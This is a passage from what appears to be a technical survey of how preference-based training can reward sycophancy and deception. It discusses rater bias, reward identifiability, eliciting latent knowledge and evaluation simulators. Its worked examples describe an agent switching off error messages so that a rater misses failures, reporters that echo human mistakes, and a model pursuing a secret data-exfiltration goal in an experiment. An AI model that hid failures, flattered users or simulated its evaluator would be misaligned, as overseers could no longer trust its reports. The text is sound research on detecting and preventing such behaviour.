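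The explanation seems to be who wrote the answers. For about half the data, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small one wrote all the rejected answers, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When the researchers swapped the labels on this part of the data and trained on it, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Training had apparently picked up a general difference between the two models that no single comparison showed. This kind of training has no separate reward model, but it has an implied reward, which grows with the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. Developers can therefore still score matched answers, and the result may differ from what they would expect from the data.

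Written instructions to avoid sycophancy don't guarantee that a reward will penalize it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward fitted to the judgments of a language model that followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the principles explicitly discourage it.

Flattery in a finished model does not prove that the reward favoured it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A reward that scores honest and flattering answers about equally would produce something like this, because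 it leaves the model's starting odds unchanged. So would a reward that favours flattery on some prompts and honesty on others, if the differences cancel out. For one of the three models, OLMo 3, the score on a test of giving in to users' objections rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent, whereas Blank and colleagues saw the rate more than double on a different test. Both results may well be right, which is a good reason to measure the reward directly.

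### How many comparisons a near tie needs

Suppose raters pick the honest answer with probability 0.5 + ε, and a developer uses a majority vote to find out which answer they favour. If ε is positive and the T comparisons are independent, the majority points the wrong way with probability at most

exp( −2Tε² )

Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 1.5/ε²:

| Probability of picking the honest answer | Reward gap under Bradley-Terry | Comparisons for 95 percent confidence |
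|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 600 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 15,000 |
| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula is cautious. A normal approximation gives about 270 and 6,800 comparisons for the first two rows.

These numbers are for a single prompt. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, so 600 comparisons per prompt would have meant almost 20 million in total. Developers can pool prompts, but only if the raters lean the same way on all of them. If the raters lean towards honesty by 0.05 on half the prompts and towards flattery by 0.05 on the other half, the opposite gaps cancel and the pooled ε is zero.

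Votes are rarely fully independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking that they agree doesn't remove it. Even a slight correlation greatly reduces the information in a large set of votes. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.01, 600 votes carry about as much information as 86 independent ones, and no number of votes carries more than 100 independent ones would.

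### Why a gap needs an outside check

A majority vote finds the answer that raters favour. If they pick the honest answer with probability 0.45, then 600 comparisons give 95 percent confidence that they favour the flattering one. A developer who doesn't know which answer is true sees a clear, repeatable preference but can't tell whether to train towards it or away from it. The procedure at the start of this section avoids this problem because someone already knows the correct answers. Applying its results to questions that nobody can check assumes that raters have the same preference on those questions, and the crowd-workers' trouble with hard misconceptions is a reason to doubt that assumption.

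Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how many comparisons developers need when ratings are biased on some prompts. The paper imagines two possible worlds, called + and −, that differ only in which answer is better on a fraction α of prompts, the hard ones. On these, raters pick the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. According to the paper's main theorem, with n comparisons the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

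(γ/4) · exp( −nακ ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from using one world's best policy in the other. The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, which suggests that enough comparisons would solve the problem.

But the setup, read literally, doesn't support that hope. Take ε = 0.1, and let the two answers be a correction and an agreement:

| World | Better answer | Raters pick the better answer | Raters pick the correction |
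|---|---|---|---|
| + | Correction | 60% | 60% |
| − | Agreement | 40% | 60% |

The developer sees only the last column, which is the same in both worlds because changing worlds both swaps the better answer and reverses the raters' bias. The developer therefore can't tell the worlds apart, however many comparisons they collect, just as with the two worlds in which antibiotics do and don't cure flu. The paper's κ measures the difference between 60 and 40 percent in the third column, but a developer can't fill in that column without already knowing which answer was better.

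The theorem's lower bound still holds in these worlds, but it is far too low, because the loss in the worse world never falls below γ/2, however large n becomes. The paper's other main result fails. Under that result, developers with a flag marking the hard prompts would be able to bring the loss below any target η with about log(γ/η) / (2αε²) comparisons.

Both results make sense if raters pick the better answer with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. With ε = 0.1, they would pick the correction 60 percent of the time in one world and 40 percent in the other, so a majority vote would eventually identify the better answer. But this assumes raters are right more often than not, which leaves out raters who are systematically wrong. It is the ordinary near tie in the table of sample sizes, whose numbers don't depend on Gaikwad's two worlds.

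A flag for bad prompts would still be useful, because developers could concentrate on, for example, the 1 percent of prompts where ratings are unreliable. But a developer who sees a flag on the antibiotics prompt learns only that the raters can't be trusted there, not whether antibiotics cure flu. If the developer also knew that raters were usually wrong on flagged prompts, reversing their choices would help, but the ratings don't contain that information. Gaikwad suggests estimating the bias from a set of comparisons that someone has judged separately, such as a doctor for the antibiotics prompt.

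## What comparisons can reveal when raters cannot see the truth

If every rater knew whatever mattered about the answers, as a doctor does on the antibiotics prompt, their choices would tell a developer almost everything about what they want. Skalse and colleagues prove this for raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. The function σ gives a different probability for every difference in value, so a developer can run it backwards:

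G(u) − G(v) = log( P / (1 − P) )

Here u and v are two outcomes, P is the probability that raters pick u, and G is the value they place on an outcome. Comparisons therefore fix the value of every outcome up to a constant. (This assumes the developer knows how consistently raters choose. Otherwise the unit of the scale is unknown too.)

The result depends on raters sometimes picking the worse outcome. A rater who never did so would reveal only the order of the outcomes, for example that a true answer beats "I don't know", which beats a false answer. That isn't enough to decide whether a model that is 60 percent sure should answer. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one is worth 0, answering is worth 0.6 on average, so the model should answer if "I don't know" is worth 0.5 but admit that it doesn't know if that is worth 0.9.

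### A harmless kind of ambiguity

Many tasks take several steps, each with its own reward. Comparing complete attempts fixes the totals but not how each total divides among the steps. Take a model that can look up a medical guideline before it answers:

| Step | One reward | Another reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the guideline | 0 | 0.5 |
| Then gives a true answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then gives a false answer | 0 | −0.5 |

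Under both rewards, a look-up followed by a true answer earns 1 in total, and a look-up followed by a false answer earns 0. No comparison of complete attempts can distinguish the two rewards, but both lead to the same behaviour.

The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which has the general form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Action a takes the model from state s to state s′. The function Φ gives every state a number, with 0 for states where the task is over, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. In the table, γ is 1, and Φ is 0.5 once the model has looked up the guideline and 0 otherwise. When we add up the rewards along an attempt, the Φ of each state between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the Φ of the starting state remains. The totals for all attempts at the task shift by the same amount,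 so the best policy stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons of complete attempts leave only two things undetermined: potential shaping and the rewards for steps that never occur where the developers collect the data. Errors in the rewards for those steps do no harm until the setting changes. For example, ratings of a model without web access don't determine how it should use a search engine.

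### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same rule of choice but lets the rater see only an observation, such as the text of an answer or a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened from that observation.

A matrix B records these beliefs. It has a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible course of events, and each entry is the probability the rater gives to that course of events after seeing that observation. If G lists the value of every course of events, the product B·G gives the value the rater expects behind each observation. The rater then chooses between observations o and o′ with probability

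P(o beats o′) = σ( (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′) )

G affects the choices only through B·G, so any change to G that averages to zero in every row of B leaves the choices unchanged. The set of all such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B.

Some of them may be impossible, however, because the values in G are totals of rewards for individual states, and the same state can occur in many courses of events. Raising the reward for one state changes the total of every course of events that passes through it, including some that the rater may see clearly. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards along each course of events, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all lists of totals that some reward could produce.

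Lang and colleagues prove that another objective G̃ fits unlimited feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, and ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets. The set ker B ∩ im Γ is called the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the objective up to a constant, as it does with fully informed raters. If it contains anything else, the objectives that fit the feedback may require different behaviour, which never happens with potential shaping. This all assumes that the developer knows B.

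### An objective that prizes falsehood

A one-step case shows how bad the ambiguity can be. A rater reads an answer that agrees with the user and thinks it is 80 percent likely to be true. Let a be the value of a true answer and b the value of a false one, and let a blank answer be worth 0. This rater values truth at 1 and falsehood at 0, so the answer is worth 0.8 to them and they pick it over a blank one 69 percent of the time. A developer who knows the rater's belief can conclude that

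0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8

The rater's real values, a = 1 and b = 0, solve this equation, but so do a = 0 and b = 4. A rater who wanted falsehoods would have made the same choices, because a 20 percent chance of something worth 4 is also worth 0.8. In the theorem's terms, G′ lowers the value of truth by 1 and raises the value of falsehood by 4, and these changes cancel in the rater's average. More answers that the rater thinks are 80 percent likely to be true only give the same equation again.

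Checking one answer removes the ambiguity. If the rater is certain that an answer is true, its value is a. A rater who wants truth picks it over a blank answer 73 percent of the time, while a rater who wants falsehood picks it only 50 percent of the time. Once a is known to be 1, the equation gives b = 0.

Any answer that the rater believes to a different degree adds a second equation, so the rater doesn't need to be certain. If the same rater thinks a correction of the user is 20 percent likely to be true, the correction is worth 0.2 to someone who wants truth and 3.2 to someone who wants falsehood.

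But using the correction in this way assumes that a true correction is worth as much as a true agreement. Without that assumption there are four unknown values and only two equations, and the following objective also gives the agreement 0.8 and the correction 0.2:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 0 | 4 |
| Corrects the user | 1 | 0 |

A model that was trained to maximise this objective and could tell which answers were true would agree with every user who was wrong. Ruling out all such objectives requires checking one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user.

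The tied antibiotics prompt is worse because the rater has no idea which answer is true. Both answers get the same row in B, and each reward of 2 gives the same equation, 0.5a + 0.5b = 2, so comparing them adds nothing. Truth could be worth 4 and falsehood 0, or the reverse, or both could be worth 2.

A developer who has established that the rater wants truth still doesn't know whether antibiotics cure flu, and the argument from two worlds with the same scores applies as before. Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees everything the rater misses, so in their setting the policy supplies the facts. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that must infer the hidden facts using an imperfect model of its surroundings. The paper's bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks with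 more comparisons and another that doesn't, because it depends on how wrong the model is.

### What ordinary training does with such ratings

Ordinary RLHF does not account for the rater's beliefs. It treats the value the rater expects as the real value, so it trains the policy to do whatever looks best to the rater.

Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can also switch off error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so let a hidden failure be worth −6.

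If the log ends after the driver, either the agent never tried to install CUDA, for a total of 1, or it failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, so hiding it looks better. If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

| What the agent does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
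|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with error messages off | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to switch off the error messages. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and the rater also overestimates it by more on average. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Flattery can also meet it if a rater gives false agreement more credit than it deserves.

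Suspicion helps up to a point. With these numbers, training stops favoring hidden errors once the rater thinks a log that ends after the driver is more than 83 percent likely to conceal a failure. But suspicion can cause a different problem. In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a numerical library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the rater takes silence to mean that the agent skipped NumPy, training teaches the agent to print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The rater underestimates the agent by less, but the true value of the agent's work falls. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

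They also prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation, training must produce at least one of these two faults whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best one doesn't look best. The value a rater sees is the true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A worse policy can therefore look better than the truly best one only if its average overestimate is larger or its average underestimate is smaller.

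### Training that allows for the rater's belief

Lang and colleagues then built the matrix B into the fitting of the reward and tried this on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. They chose four cases in which ordinary training fails:

| Task and chance of success | What the rater infers from a missing message | Ordinary training | Training that uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
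| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely a hidden failure | Tries CUDA openly | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely a silent success | Skips NumPy | Installs it quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely a silent success | Prints a long log | Installs it quietly (best) |

The new method found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The ratings therefore determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the ratings, but so does a reward of 0 for success with messages on and 20 with messages off. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would switch off error messages every time.

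The second case has the same ambiguity, and the authors attribute its good result to luck, so only the two NumPy cases are real successes. In those cases, a silent log could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent skipped it. That log alone gives one equation with two unknowns, but the rater sees the other steps clearly in other logs, so the developer already knows that installing Python is worth 1. If the rater thinks a silent log is 90 percent likely to mean success and values the log at 5.5, then 1 + 0.9 × (reward for NumPy) = 5.5, and the reward is 5. The ambiguity disappears because the same rewards occur in several courses of events, which is the restriction that im Γ expresses.

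These simulations are tiny, with 28 pairs of possible event sequences and raters who follow the model exactly. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some objectives that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training would. Modelling the rater's belief therefore does not guarantee improvement while more than one objective fits the feedback.

### Finding out what raters believe

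In practice a developer can only estimate B. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes only a small error in the objective. How small depends on how different the rows of B are. Say our truth-loving rater thinks one answer is 80 percent likely to be true and another 70 percent, and so values them at 0.8 and 0.7. The developer gets the first belief right but thinks the second is 85 percent, and solves

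0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8
0.85a + 0.15b = 0.7

The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 2.4, so misjudging one belief by 15 percentage points makes a rater who wants truth appear to prefer falsehood.

A developer may not be able to estimate raters' beliefs from the ratings themselves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will ever be completely right. They also cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann on algorithms that learn both a person's values and their way of choosing from one stream of behaviour. An algorithm that looks for the simplest joint explanation can always settle on one that gets the values badly wrong.

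*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates while an observer sees only the choices. If this person mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40 percent of the time seems to them to work 70 percent of the time. They will behave exactly like someone who judges outcomes correctly and whose option works 70 percent of the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart, even after watching indefinitely.

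The observer can intervene to help reveal bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures that contradict their expectations, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two almost perfectly, if the biased person was confident at the start. The test can miss other biases, because a person who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly will respond to forced failures just as an unbiased person does. A comparable test for raters might show them answers that the developer knows to be false and see whether they change their minds, though nobody in this group of papers tries it.

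### What other kinds of data add

The checked answer in the one-step case is an example of a general result. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But they also find that most popular sources leave similar ambiguities when all the data come from one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several.

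*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how changing an agent's environment can help reveal its rewards. The method infers rewards from the agent's actions, without any ratings. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it likes y too.

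If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, a short procedure recovers all the rewards, except for the zero and unit of the scale, which don't affect behaviour. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keeps the winners until only the best state is left. The worst state is found in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 30 percent chance of the best state, the state's reward lies 30 percent of the way from worst to best. With 100 states, about 24 experiments can place every reward to within a thousandth of the full range.

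Choosing the environments well still mattered when the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. With a single maze, the best reward estimate was off by more than 5 for at least one square, when the largest reward was 10.

All this relies on an agent that knows what each option leads to and always chooses the best one. A developer could likewise vary whether users are right and see whether raters prefer answers that are true or answers that agree with the user. That works only for questions the raters can answer, because a rater who doesn't know whether antibiotics cure flu will be just as unsure with a different user.

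Another proposal adds ratings of single answers. Because raters disagree, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer both an average reward r and a spread s. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s. The model predicts that raters prefer the first of two answers 76 percent of the time if the averages are 1 and 0 with spreads of 1, and also if they are 10 and 0 with spreads of 10. The scale matters because larger rewards act like a larger β in training.

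Their solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each answer: is it better than a low threshold τ₁, and is it better than a higher threshold τ₂? If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two shares of yes votes, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds of 0 and 2, an answer that 84 percent of raters place above the first and 16 percent above the second has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its average is 1 and its spread is 1. This calculation assumes that the bell curve is the right shape and that everyone uses the same thresholds. Fang and colleagues' experiments on real datasets used labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so any bias in those judges carries over. The method fixes the scale of the rewards, but if raters find the correction and the agreement acceptable equally often and good equally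 often, both answers still get the same average and spread.

The last approach uses the identity of the raters. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, try to learn from the ratings which raters are consistently wrong, so that a developer can reverse their choices. They give rater k a trust value α_k and assume that

P(rater k picks u over v) = σ( α_k · (R(u) − R(v)) )

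Reliable raters have a positive trust value α, raters who choose at random have an α of zero, and raters who consistently prefer the worse option have a negative α. If the comparisons connect all the outcomes, and enough raters judge some of the same pairs, unlimited data determine all the rewards and trust values except for a constant, a common scale and the overall sign. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can learn from the data which raters disagree, but not which side is right.

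Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by majority. Their method starts by giving every rater equal weight, so the larger group sets the direction. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who was consistently wrong, but never with one reliable rater and three who were consistently wrong. If three raters share the user's belief in antibiotics and the fourth is a doctor, the method will learn to reverse the doctor's choices.

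A single comparison with a known right answer would determine the sign. But the method gives each rater one trust value for all subjects, so a known answer about capital cities would help with questions about antibiotics only if the raters who are reliable on capitals are also reliable on medicine.

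## Why correct ratings in training still do not single out the honest model

The ratings discussed so far were tied, biased or based on only part of what happened. A developer could avoid these faults by training only on questions that raters can check, with a doctor to rate medical answers and a historian to rate historical ones. Suppose every rating is correct and the model learns to answer all these questions truthfully. People will still ask it questions that nobody can check, and its truthful answers in training don't determine how it will answer those.

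### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. A camera films the vault, and an AI runs security equipment that is too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video people would like.

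Some actions make the video look good without keeping the diamond safe. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond in its place, so that the owner sees only a diamond. To predict this video correctly, the predictor has to account for the screen, so its calculations must include the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in cases like this.

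The natural approach is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases they are sure about. They might let a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing only the actions and the predicted video.

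| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people rate the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief uses a screen with a visible edge | The diamond and the edge | No | No | Yes |
| A thief uses a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

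The reporters differ only in the last row, so both get a perfect score in training. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it copies their mistakes. Training can produce a human simulator that has no motive to deceive, because reproducing human reasoning may be easier to learn than decoding the predictor's calculations.

### A tie between policies

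On the antibiotics prompt, the rater gave the same reward to two answers to one question. In the vault example, the true answer earns more than the false one in every case that people rate. The tie there is between two policies that give the same answers in all the rated cases and different answers elsewhere.

Suppose a doctor rates a model's answers to 1,000 medical questions, giving 1 point to each answer that seems true, and every rating is correct. An honest, well-informed policy scores 1,000, and so does a policy that always says what this doctor would conclude. The doctor also has an outdated belief about a rare disease that none of the questions mentions. The two policies would give different answers to a patient with that disease. Another 10,000 correct ratings would raise both scores to 11,000.

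An informed rater can break a tie between two answers, but the doctor here is already informed about every question in training. Breaking the tie between the policies takes a case where the doctor would be wrong and somebody else supplies the truth. (In Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem, even unlimited feedback leaves several objectives open. Here, correct feedback on the missing cases would settle the matter, but nobody can give it.)

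Even then, the new case rules out only the imitation of that particular doctor. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with the vault. Suppose a person could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. A human operator exploits number 9 and labels the case as tampering, while an observer who thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer now loses points, but one that simulates a more careful person who checks all 100 does not. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. If AI assistants teach people more physics, the reporter can simulate those better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process that also explains it to people, so the predictor could still use knowledge that people lack.

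### Beliefs and rewards in a diagram

Friedl and colleagues turn this story into theorems using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a circle to a square means the decision-maker sees that fact before deciding.

In their example, a model answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from these measurements to the model's answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model may be able to infer it, but the developers have no record of it and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.

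The diagrams can also represent a change in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers against another weather station. A good model would stop using the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that produces a policy for each set of circumstances, and call the agent robustly capable if its policy earns the highest expected reward in every set.

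One diagram describes the world as it is, and another describes it as the model believes it to be. Let Y be the fact that a question asks about. The answer y is honest if, for every possible alternative ŷ,

Pr_A( Y = y | what the model observes ) ≥ Pr_A( Y = ŷ | what the model observes )

Here Pr_A is probability according to the model's own diagram. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding truth can also encourage honesty in less well-informed agents. For example, a video replay might check every call a referee makes, with the referee earning a bonus for each correct one. Because the replay is never wrong, the referee's best policy is to say what seems most likely.

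Most evaluators are sometimes wrong, so Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess. The human simulator in the vault is one example, but the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

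### Systematic and random mistakes

Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator is wrong about 100 of them:

| The evaluator's mistakes | Expected score of the honest policy | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 900 | 900 |
| All the questions about herbal remedies, and no others | 900 | 1,000 |

If the evaluator's mistakes are random, no model can predict them, so the true answer is the best guess at what the evaluator will say. But if the mistakes all concern one subject, such as herbal remedies, a model can learn to give the evaluator's answer on that subject and the true answer on others.

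Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. When the questions are yes-or-no and the model knows the answers, a mistake is therefore learnable only if the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on some kind of question the model can recognise. An evaluator who misjudges 40 percent of herbal remedies, in no discernible pattern, still rewards the true answer more often than the false one.

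Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. This is because the reward depends on matching the evaluator, so an agent that earns the most reward must match the evaluator even where it believes something else.

The theorem covers only agents that earn the highest possible reward, and real training often stops short of that. With the KL penalty from earlier, a model that starts out honest about herbal remedies 95 percent of the time would still be honest 87 percent of the time after training at β = 1. At β = 10, where the penalty is a tenth as strong, it would be honest less than 0.1 percent of the time. Learnable mistakes thus always push the model towards imitation, but how far depends on the strength of training.

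### When the feedback is faultless

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label is right, but the engineer would overlook the bugs in some unusually tricky code that isn't in the training set.

The goal of saying whether the code is correct and the goal of saying what the engineer would conclude fit this training equally well. Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous between two goals when both make the same policies optimal in all training circumstances. Their theorem states that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, and the training procedure is indifferent between robustly capable agents, the procedure may produce an evaluation simulator. To prove it, they construct an agent that matches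 the evaluator everywhere. This agent gets full marks in training but gives wrong answers on the tricky code.

Theorem 5.1 describes what every fully capable agent will do, whereas Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator. It gives no probability, and would hold whether this happened in nearly every run or in one run in a million.

The definition of indifference makes the result weaker still. A procedure is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The proof shows that correct feedback leaves the evaluation simulator among the agents with full marks. If we assume that developers can't rule out any agent with full marks, it follows almost at once that they can't rule out the simulator. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no strategy based only on behaviour and feedback produces an honest agent with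 certainty. The theorem doesn't establish that for a procedure that reliably favours honest agents for some other reason.

There are three ways out, one for each assumption that might fail:

- The procedure may not be indifferent. Among agents with equal scores, training might favour the honest one, perhaps because it is simpler.
- Developers may be able to use more than behaviour, for example by reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity.
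- The evaluator may never be wrong about anything people will ask. An evaluation simulator would then give the same answers as an honest agent.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers describe the world using the same facts. Without this assumption, the problem is harder, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about something that has no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

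The paper compares ELK with auctions, where honesty can benefit bidders when they bid. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, because the winner receives it. A model in use typically gets no reward for its answers, so any honesty it shows has to carry over from training.

### Does honesty carry over?

Experiments are needed to find out whether a model more easily learns to say what is true or to say what this engineer, with their blind spots, would conclude. Many people expect the first rule to be easier, because it seems simpler and a language model has already learned a great deal about the world. Christiano and colleagues also find this plausible. But people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so the models have also learned a lot about what people believe.

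The most encouraging result comes from Li, Phuong and Tan's *Spilling the Beans* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it said truthfully, when asked, whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one task, it had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address.

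When the researchers asked about secret goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and claimed to have one in at most 1 percent of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. A model that had learned to admit only what a questioner could look up would have kept its goal secret, so these results are evidence that honesty can carry over to a very different situation.

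It is also a fairly favourable case. The secret goal was written out in the model's instructions, so reporting it required no difficult inference or translation. The wording of the questions mattered too, and more open questions led to more denials. (The training made the model confess, but it pursued its secret goals as often as before.)

The evidence on moving from easy questions to hard ones is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They assumed that

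P( model j answers question i correctly ) = σ( θ_j − b_i )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b in place of the two rewards. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other groups.

The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to the ones they had trained on. The gains shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original. On one broad knowledge test, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on other easy ones, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half. Hase and colleagues had earlier found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data. Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their own finer difficulty groups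 and partly to their measure of difficulty, which often had little to do with what people find hard.

That last point limits how far the study's results apply to ELK, where the questions are hard for people to check but may be easy for the model. A model may also fail a hard question because it doesn't know the answer. The results therefore weaken the hope that training on easy questions is enough, but they don't show that models switched from saying what is true to saying what people believe.

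In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared methods that learn from easy labelled examples with methods that use no labels, on data where another feature competes with truth. One task was to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from a pair. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the researchers used a prompt about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness.

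Model size made a large difference in a third test. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe ranked a malicious example as more suspicious than a safe one 87 percent of the time on a model with 70 billion parameters, and 67 percent of the time on a model with 8 billion. Chance would be 50 percent. No method was reliable across all the tests. The researchers also warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

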